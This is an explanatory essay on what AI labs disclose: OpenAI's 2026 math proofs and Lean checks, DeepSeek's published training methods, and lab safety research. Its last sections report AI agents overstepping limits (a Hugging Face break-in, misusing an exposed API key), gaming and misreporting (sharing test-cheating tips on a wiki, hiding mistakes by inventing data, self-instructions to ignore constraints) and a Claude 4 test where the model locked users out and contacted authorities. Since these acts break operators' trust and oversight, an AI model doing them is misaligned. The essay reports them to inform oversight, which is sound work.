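In 2026 OpenAI published a series of mathematical results from unreleased models, and mathematicians had to judge them knowing almost nothing about how OpenAI had made the models. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a February post on ten research-level problems, acknowledged that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review.

In August OpenAI announced ten more results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and that the company took responsibility for their correctness. Mathematicians soon complained that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University recognised a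 key argument from a paper he had co-written in 2016.

OpenAI first announced that no one had made progress on the problems' main result for at least a decade, but later reworded the claim. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge mathematician, thought OpenAI's researchers had tried to give proper credit in the paper on his subject, and blamed the company's publicity for the exaggeration. A referee who knew the field would probably have caught both issues.

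On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down and carries a $1 million Millennium Prize. OpenAI had described the result on a press call before publishing the proof, according to The Next Web. Within days more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter about AI companies' conduct. They wrote that companies often rushed to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or cite earlier work, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*.

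OpenAI then announced an independent advisory group of nine mathematicians. Its members take no money from the company and can publish advice that OpenAI hasn't asked for, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*.

In the largest release, on 6 October, OpenAI put 722 manuscripts online in 372 groups of results and disclosed that it had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems. That rate helps readers judge the model, because the manuscripts alone don't show how often it failed.

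ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reported that the advisory group wanted companies to publish all prompts and reasoning. OpenAI gave summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, because labs could then get ahead of everyone else in the field. OpenAI refused, saying it needed such tests to develop its tools.

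The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the whole release. It called publishing more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, in a statement quoted in The Indian Express article *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

### What a formal proof can verify

Many of the manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the code, so an outsider can download the code, confirm that it contains no gaps or extra assumptions, and run the checker without knowing anything about the model. No outsider could check OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss in this way.

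About 42% of the October proofs, or roughly 300 manuscripts, had no Lean version, according to the Arabic news site Elbadil. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, all from this group. That rate is low, but it includes only the errors that people found in the first days.

A successful check shows that the theorem in the code is true. It doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with the polynomial

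$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

which is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factored it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. That can't be right, since at $x = 0$ it gives −1 and the polynomial gives 1. Asked to turn this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the code. The faulty proof now appeared to have a certificate.

They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. One of its lemmas states that

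$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

Here $F$ is a smooth function, $N^{-1}F$ is the solution to an equation with input $F$, and $\|\cdot\|_{C^m}$ measures how large a function and its derivatives up to order $m$ can get. The corresponding Lean code proves a weaker statement, with $m+5$ in place of $m+4$, so it requires control over one more derivative of $F$. The paper's argument uses the sum of $(1+|k|)^{-3}$ over all pairs $k$ of whole numbers. That sum is finite, so the stronger statement may well be true, but the Lean code doesn't confirm it. For another estimate, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

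Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models might have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper has to check it by hand.

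Lean also can't establish where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related equations with the help of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of building on their work. OpenAI denied using it and said it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. But in a statement quoted by Willison, it said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. To settle that question, someone would have to search the training data, which OpenAI keeps private.

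### The Yang–Mills committee

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and released the proofs of two immediately. The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another Millennium Prize problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles, but OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part.

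OpenAI's model wrote the proof on 9 September, and the Lean version was ready on 16 October, according to the announcement quoted by Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). OpenAI gave the 1,147-page manuscript to five physicists led by David Gross, who decided to keep it private until they had checked it. OpenAI's advisory group called for it to be released immediately.

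The physicists argued that they had a responsibility to check such an important claim before distributing it. That would be a good reason if the claim had been private too, but OpenAI had already announced it. A journal's referees also read manuscripts in confidence, but the journal picks them, whereas OpenAI picked this committee. Woit pointed out that only one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, was an expert in this kind of proof.

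On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied that the Lean code matched the problem, and published about a million lines of it. It still withheld the manuscript, which its members said they did "not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Within hours, other groups began using AI to write readable explanations of the code. The committee released the manuscript later that month, acknowledging the controversy over its decision. Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* described the committee's assessments of OpenAI's related claims about other theories as "highly incomplete".

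By then Woit had raised a more serious objection. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that OpenAI proved a weak form of existence that the official problem statement explicitly excludes. Woit's reading is open to dispute, because Edward Witten, who wrote that statement with Jaffe, called the proof a "very important milestone". Lean can't settle the matter, because people have to decide whether the theorem in the code is the one the prize requires. Woit published his objection the day after the code came out, more than two weeks after OpenAI announced the result.

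## How much do DeepSeek and other open-weight labs reveal?

DeepSeek publishes far more about how it builds its models than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic do. Its reports give the architecture, the main training settings and enough numbers to work out the training compute. They reveal very little about the training data, and most other companies that release open-weight models disclose no more about theirs.

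### The design of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released the weights of V3 in December 2024, along with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It trained the model on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Most of the design choices described in the report save memory or computing time.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it computes with only some of its parameters at a time: 37 billion of 671 billion for each token. Of its 61 layers, 58 each contain 256 small networks called experts, plus one more that processes every token. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and the model combines their outputs.

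Routers tend to favour a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. The usual remedy is to penalise imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert $i$ an adjustable bias $b_i$ and picked the eight experts with the highest values of

$$s_i + b_i$$

where $s_i$ is the router's score. After each training step it lowered the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raised the bias of underloaded ones by the same amount. The bias affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their outputs get. DeepSeek compared the two methods on a model with 229 billion parameters. The new one raised the score on HumanEval, the programming test, from 40.2% to 46.3%, but MMLU fell from 68.3% to 67.2%.

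The second saving is in attention. While a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them. V3 has 128 attention heads, each with a 128-number key and a 128-number value per token. A standard Transformer of that size would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores a compressed vector of 512 numbers, from which it can rebuild the keys and values, and another 64 numbers that carry the token's position. The total is 576, about 57 times fewer.

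DeepSeek also used an 8-bit number format for much of the training, instead of the usual 16-bit one. 8-bit numbers take half the memory and the chips can multiply them about twice as fast, but they are less precise. If one very large value shares a scale with thousands of small ones, the small ones may round to zero. DeepSeek gave each strip of 128 intermediate values its own scale, so a large value affects only the others in its strip. It also found that the chips lost precision when adding up many products, so it moved the running totals into a 32-bit format after every 128 multiplications.

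The V3 report lists changes that DeepSeek wants from chip makers. For example, DeepSeek had to set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, and would like separate hardware to do that work. This suggests one practical reason to publish, since chip makers can't design for methods they don't know about.

### What the numbers let a reader work out

With 37 billion parameters in use per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula from the GPT-3 paper gives

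$$C \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is about a twelfth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model still beat Meta's on most benchmarks.

The report also gives the chip-hours, which allow a second check. Pre-training took 2.664 million of them, so each chip performed

$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{2.664 \times 10^{6} \times 3600} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{14}$$

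operations per second. That is about 35% of an H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic and 17% in 8-bit, which is plausible. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth as many chip-hours, each chip would have had to run faster than its maximum speed. The check can't rule out that DeepSeek used more chip-hours than it reported, but it does rule out a wildly low claim.

Extending the length of text that V3 can handle took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million chip-hours, which at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour gives the well-known figure of $5.576 million.

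People often quote that figure as the cost of developing V3, but DeepSeek warned that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, and it is a notional price, since DeepSeek trained on its own cluster of 2,048 chips.

Readers can estimate a small part of what is missing. To justify two design choices, DeepSeek reported eight test runs, four on a small model and four on a larger one. By the same formula, those runs took about 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 11% as much as the main run. They are only some of the experiments behind the model. The total also excludes the training of one of DeepSeek's R1 models, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

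### R1 and checkable answers

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning but not how, and it showed users only a summary of the model's chain of thought. Four months later DeepSeek published a working method for training this kind of model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone:

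1. It started with V3's base model and a question that has a checkable answer, such as a maths problem or a programming task.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to the question, each with its reasoning.
3. A program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the code on a set of tests. Correct answers earned a reward, and so did answers in the required format.
4. DeepSeek compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

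$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

5. It then adjusted the parameters to make answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and each correct answer earns 1 point, ignoring the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. PPO, an older and widely used method, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the rewards. Comparing answers within a group removes that need.

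R1-Zero's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples at this stage. But the company acknowledged that the base model's pre-training data included a lot of mathematics and code, so R1-Zero hadn't learned to reason from nothing.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and several further stages of training. It published the scores after every stage, which show that the AIME score fell to 59.0% after the first and later recovered to 79.8%. Another lab that uses the same method will know to expect the early drop.

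Within days, before the end of January 2025, Jiayi Pan of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues reported a similar effect in a model with 3 billion parameters, which learned an arithmetic game for about $30 worth of computing. The game is much easier than competition mathematics, so they reproduced the principle but not DeepSeek's result. Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models, started a project called Open R1 to rebuild what DeepSeek had left out, chiefly the training data and the training code.

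Researchers could also work directly with the weights. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) made new models from the weights of DeepSeek's existing ones. It credits R1 with being the first reasoning model to disclose its full chain of thought, although Alibaba had released QwQ, a smaller model with visible reasoning, two months earlier.

### What DeepSeek withholds

The V3 report describes the training data as 14.8 trillion "high-quality and diverse tokens", with more mathematics, code and languages than V2's. Unlike the GPT-3 paper, the report doesn't name the sources or give their shares in its section on data. The R1 paper, as revised for *Nature*, adds that V3's pre-training data consisted of web pages and e-books, but it doesn't identify the e-books.

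DeepSeek was hardly more specific about V4, which it released in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) mentions emphasizing long documents, such as scientific papers, and filtering out automatically generated web pages. The model card, DeepSeek (2026), divides the pre-training data into "public data" and "licensed data", the same two categories OpenAI used for GPT-4. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that the V4 paper names no datasets or licence sources.

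Copyright is probably one reason these labs reveal less about their training data than about their architectures. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that unclear copyright and complicated licences make it risky to share data. Describing an attention mechanism gives an author no grounds to sue, but publishing a list of e-books might. Data is also expensive to collect and clean, so a competitor could save a lot of money by copying it.

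The missing data is a serious gap for outside researchers. Tan and colleagues compare open weights with traditional open-source software, where anyone can read the code and rebuild the program. Weights alone are "only the finished artifact". Researchers can observe what the model does, but they can't fully trace the reasons or verify the company's safety claims.

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that companies with open flagship models were more transparent on average than the rest, but that they fell into two groups. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the 35 that OpenAI scored for o3, a closed model.

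OpenAI scored higher than DeepSeek, which publishes its learning rates, partly because many of the index's points have nothing to do with training. American companies tended to do better on the questions about how people use a model. DeepSeek and Alibaba also didn't write their own reports for the index, which usually meant a lower score. A researcher who wants to build a model would learn more from DeepSeek's 30-odd pages on V3's design and training than from OpenAI's answers to the index.

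### Downloads of models with undisclosed data

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied Hugging Face downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, using the site's complete records from June 2020 to August 2025. These records cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. Trained annotators also collected details, such as the training data, for 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads.

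The share of downloads that went to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded models that came without their training data more often than models that met the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

The figures also depend on which models people want, so they don't show that any particular company became more secretive. Before late 2022 most downloads were of small models that classify text or measure how similar two texts are. They averaged 217 million parameters, and many came from researchers who used well-known public datasets. People have since turned to much larger models that generate text and images. A switch by everyone from Google's BERT to Alibaba's Qwen would lower the share even if neither company changed its policy.

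The change still matters to anyone who works with the models, because they are now much less likely to be able to find out what data a popular new model was trained on. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, DeepSeek accounted for 9.6% of downloads and Qwen 4.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most downloaded.

### OLMo

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, discloses more than DeepSeek does. It releases the weights, training data and code for its OLMo language models, along with intermediate versions saved during training. Researchers can search the data for benchmark questions, which they can't do for DeepSeek's V3. They can also restart training from a saved version with one thing changed and see what difference it makes.

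OLMo's makers don't have a commercial product to protect, and their models are smaller. The table compares one of them with some Chinese open-weight models, using the $6ND$ formula for training compute:

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Can outsiders download the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Yes |
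| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |

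DeepSeek-V3 used less than three times as much compute as OLMo 2, whose training data is public, so releasing the data is possible at close to V3's scale. V4-Pro used about eight times as much as OLMo 2. Tan and colleagues doubt that nonprofits and volunteers can keep up with this growth without public money.

### Are the Chinese labs closing too?

DeepSeek disclosed V4's architecture in as much detail as V3's. To handle texts of up to a million tokens, V4 merges the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens. Some layers merge them in groups of 4 and then use only the most relevant entries (1,024 in V4-Pro). Other layers merge them in groups of 128 and use all the merged entries. At a million tokens, V4-Pro's keys and values take up a tenth as much memory as those of its predecessor, V3.2.

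The V4 paper also reports that the model's loss repeatedly jumped during training, even after DeepSeek returned to an earlier saved version. DeepSeek found two remedies. One was to use a slightly older copy of the model to choose the experts for each token, which slowed training by about 20% while it was switched on. The other was to cap extreme values inside the experts. DeepSeek admitted that it didn't fully understand why these worked and said it was "sharing them openly" so that others could investigate. Very few universities train models large enough to need such advice, so the main beneficiaries are probably DeepSeek's direct competitors.

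DeepSeek seems to have become more guarded about hardware and cost. The V3 paper gave chip-hours and a dollar figure in its introduction and had a section on the computing cluster. The V4 paper's introduction gives neither figure, and its table of contents lists no section on the cluster. Observers had to guess which chips were used. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, concluded in *DeepSeek V4* that the model "probably still relied on Nvidia GPUs". The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which may have made DeepSeek reluctant to list the chips it has.

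DeepSeek kept V4 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the weights. Lambda's blog post *DeepSeek v4* contrasts this with other Chinese labs, which it reports have been moving to their own open-weight licences. Lambda is a vendor that rents out AI chips and mentions this only in passing, and a licence governs how people may use a model, not how much its maker reveals. Alibaba pulled back more clearly in September 2025, when it withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time. But Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1, with 1.1 trillion and 754 billion parameters, were still open-weight models in spring 2026. So some Chinese companies are holding back their best models, but there is no general retreat yet.

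### Why publish at all?

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage, since even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up, and that DeepSeek's real value lay in its team. He thought the company lost little by publishing and earned respect, which helped it attract talented people. Google and Facebook had made a similar calculation when they hired academics in the 2010s. In its papers, DeepSeek gives a more public-spirited reason for publishing, the hope that other researchers will build on the work.

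A more sceptical explanation is that openness suits companies that are behind. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. When the leading lab publishes a method, all its competitors can use it. A follower gives away less, because the leaders probably have something just as good, and it gains users and recruits. Releasing a model openly can also hurt the leaders' business. Forkast, a trade news site, interpreted the release of DeepSeek's weights as "effectively commoditizing frontier-level reasoning", meaning that customers would no longer pay closed labs a premium for it. ChinaTalk has questioned whether DeepSeek's idealism will last.

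Being behind can't be the whole explanation, though. Mistral and xAI were also behind OpenAI, but they scored 18 and 14 on the transparency index. Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark while trying to catch up. The sceptical account also explains free weights better than it explains detailed papers. DeepSeek could have undercut OpenAI's prices by releasing R1's weights without publishing the training recipe. OpenAI probably learned little from the recipe, but publishing it helped Alibaba, Moonshot and every other company chasing the same customers.

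## What do labs publish about safety, and what do they hold back?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reveal much less about how they train their models than DeepSeek does, but all three publish research on making models safer. This is selective openness, in which a company publishes some kinds of research, usually on safety, and withholds others.

Anthropic put its policy in writing six days before OpenAI announced GPT-4. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three types:

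| Type | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Make models better at any task | More efficient language models, better reinforcement learning algorithms |
| Alignment capabilities | Train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless | Human feedback, Constitutional AI |
| Alignment science | Find out whether models really behave as intended, and how well the training methods work | Interpretability (working out what happens inside a network), red-teaming |

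Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". A year later it told Albergotti that the reason was competition. Both reasons lead to the same rule, so readers can't tell from Anthropic's publications which one matters more.

OpenAI has been less definite. In its 2018 Charter, it predicted that sharing safety research would become more important as it published less of everything else. In September 2026 it said it had tried to publish its findings about misalignment, which is when a model acts in ways its makers didn't intend. But it admitted that these disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report, or added them to a new model's system card.

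DeepMind published a paper of more than 100 pages on its approach to AI safety in 2025, the year its embargo on strategic papers became public. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind was reluctant to expose Gemini's weaknesses in safety as well as capabilities, so a safety paper apparently had to overcome the same commercial objections as any other.

### What outsiders can do with the published work

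In June 2025 OpenAI published a study of emergent misalignment, in which flawed training data makes a model misbehave far more widely than the data would suggest. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), the researchers identified features inside the model linked to toxic answers and found ways to detect and reverse the problem. Other researchers can look for similar features in open-weight models, but not in OpenAI's closed models.

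Labs also publish embarrassing test results. OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) summarises experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which advanced models behaved deceptively. In its 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic reported that when it gave the model a command line, told it to "take initiative" and showed it serious wrongdoing by its users, the model frequently took drastic action, such as locking the users out of systems or emailing the press and the police. Anyone with access to Claude 4 could try a similar test. Hostile news stories about Claude followed, coverage that a lab with the same problem could have avoided by not publishing the result.

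Policy analysts also use this work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on Anthropic's research to warn that short tests can miss harmful behaviour that appears only after repeated prompts. It also cites work by Anthropic and OpenAI suggesting that future models may learn to leave things out of their chain of thought, which gives evaluators reason not to treat a clean-looking chain of thought as proof of good behaviour.

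Some published methods use AI to do part of the safety research. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to search old ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood got worse, and then to check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. It searches only conversations from users whose settings allow it. OpenAI found that conversations where the user's mood got worse were roughly twice as likely to contain misbehaviour. Another company with a popular chatbot could copy the method, but most universities don't have a comparable store of conversations.

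### When a safety method improves the product

Anthropic's rule is hard to apply because one method can belong to two categories. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works in three steps:

1. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. If it gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

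$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher scores.

If answer A scores 2 points higher than the alternative, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. The formula is the same whatever people prefer, so training makes the model safer if they pick answers that refuse to help with a crime, and more useful and easier to sell if they pick clearer explanations.

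OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback showed how large the method's commercial benefit could be. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT.

Anthropic acknowledges that techniques such as RLHF are often economically valuable, but it still counts RLHF as safety research because its later work on Constitutional AI, automated red-teaming and debate depended on it. That's a reasonable argument, but Anthropic also classes improvements to reinforcement learning algorithms as capabilities research, so a team that improves RLHF could classify its paper as either.

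Constitutional AI is just as hard to classify. It replaces much of the human feedback with a model's own judgements, guided by written principles. In one essay, Anthropic lists it as an alignment method but also mentions it as an early sign of AI speeding up AI research.

Scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise models on tasks too difficult for them to judge alone, has the same problem. Suppose a mathematician with an AI assistant can reliably grade long proofs. A lab can use the grades to catch a model passing off flawed proofs as correct, but it can also train on them to make the model better at mathematics. Even if a paper on the method is labeled safety research, whether to publish it depends on how much it would help other labs' safety work compared with how much it would help them build stronger models.

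A paper that explains how to get around a model's refusals helps attackers as well as defenders, so a lab has good reason to fix the weakness before publishing.

### Safety research that stays inside the labs

Some ordinary safety research also goes unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. Around the same time, a participant in an AI safety research programme asked current and former lab employees about the practice. The participant was then confident that frontier labs keep some safety research internal, but much less confident about why.

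A former policy researcher at OpenAI said approval to publish had become harder to get, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. But a former member of the company's technical staff said the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems until OpenAI disbanded it, had mostly been free to publish.

A prominent Anthropic staff member said in late 2023 that the company published safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but didn't publish everything. Another said in 2025 that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. This falls short of Anthropic's 2024 statement to Albergotti that it would publish all its safety research.

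The effort of writing up results probably explains most of the gap. A small improvement to a monitoring tool may not be worth weeks of writing. Labs might also withhold safety work because it gives them an advantage. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that companies making self-driving cars were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge.

Labs have the most commercial reason to withhold safety research when it addresses problems that customers notice. A business will pay more for a model that doesn't leak the business's data or waste its money on unauthorised tasks, so a lab gains by keeping its methods for preventing these failures to itself. The risk of a global catastrophe falls on everyone, whichever supplier the business chooses. A lab therefore has less to gain commercially from withholding research on catastrophic risks, but also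 less to gain from doing that research at all.

When a lab leaves safety work unpublished, even with no intent to hide it, other teams may spend months on a problem the lab has already solved, or build stronger models without the solution. Ideas spread informally between labs in the same city, but they are less likely to reach China that way.

### OpenAI's economic research

The clearest allegation that a lab held back unfavourable results concerns economics. In December 2025 WIRED, citing four anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative effects on the economy. At least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left partly for this reason, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

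One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. He declined to comment to WIRED.

According to Particle.news' summary, *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded in an internal memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. This resembles the former policy researcher's complaint about papers without solutions. Building solutions is a sensible goal for a company, but whether a paper on job losses offers one is a poor test of the paper, because economists can measure a problem long before anyone knows how to fix it.

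OpenAI told WIRED that it had hired a chief economist and widened its economic research team's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI also runs a programme in which outside economists join the team part-time to lead their own projects.

OpenAI has since published some unflattering figures. Its August 2026 report found no correlation between companies' use of AI and their revenue per employee, and showed that business usage had stalled in late 2025 (Fortune, 2026). These findings are evidence against a general ban on publishing bad news. But the accusation was mainly that OpenAI held back evidence of AI destroying jobs, which is different from weak results for customers. The published extracts from WIRED's report don't identify a finished study that OpenAI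 blocked, so the evidence for suppression consists of the staff's accounts and the departures.

### The incidents OpenAI disclosed in September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. In early September independent researchers reported that agents had also made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, and used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in tests. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story.

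Reuters's sources said OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks. The company replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. It also denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, but accepted that it needed a standard for disclosing individual incidents.

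On 16 September it published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six cases, which IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists:

| Task or setting | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Long tasks by an unreleased research model | Told themselves to ignore their normal constraints, in 27 summaries of their own work |
| Training of GPT-5.6 Sol | Wrote instructions to hide mistakes from the user, for example by inventing missing data |
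| A question about earnings in a California county | Used someone's exposed API key (a password for an online service) without permission, then made up the figures |
| A question about large lakes | Found the answer, then uploaded a file to the internet in order to cite it |
| Separate training tasks | Exchanged messages through an internal software repository |
| Group work with local files only | Put files on public websites so that other agents could fetch them |

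The cases involving summaries are the most useful to other developers. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it writes a summary and continues from that. An instruction hidden in the summary can influence everything the model does next. Any company whose agents work this way can now search its own summaries for similar instructions.

Outsiders can't tell from the reports how common the problem is. Twenty-seven bad summaries would be alarming among 1,000 but much less so among 100 million. OpenAI warned against using its examples to estimate a rate, and said the six reports were neither a full account nor representative of the most serious cases.

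OpenAI's new framework lets any employee flag a case. Safety and alignment staff investigate it and decide whether to publish, and overruled employees can appeal to senior leadership. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. That would be much faster than before. OpenAI took about eleven months to disclose the earliest of the six incidents, which dates from October 2025.

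OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for complex cases, although it may issue an early notice. These cases generally involve other organisations, which may have been harmed. The company said the Hugging Face break-in would have counted as a complex case.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have all reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

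In the same week, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from almost nothing in February, Scripps News reported. By "leads", Anthropic means that Claude takes a task from a broad instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews the work. Anthropic also disclosed that it had about 30,000 agents at work internally at any time and used between 6% and 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring, depending on the task. Readers can't use these figures to compare how often Claude and OpenAI's models misbehave, because the two companies chose to report different things.

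### Does selective openness work?

Defenders of selective openness want safety research to advance faster than capabilities. If Anthropic publishes a better way to detect deception, its competitors can make their models safer without learning how to make them more capable. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's essay, Matuschak objected that the essay never explained whether or why other labs would pay attention.

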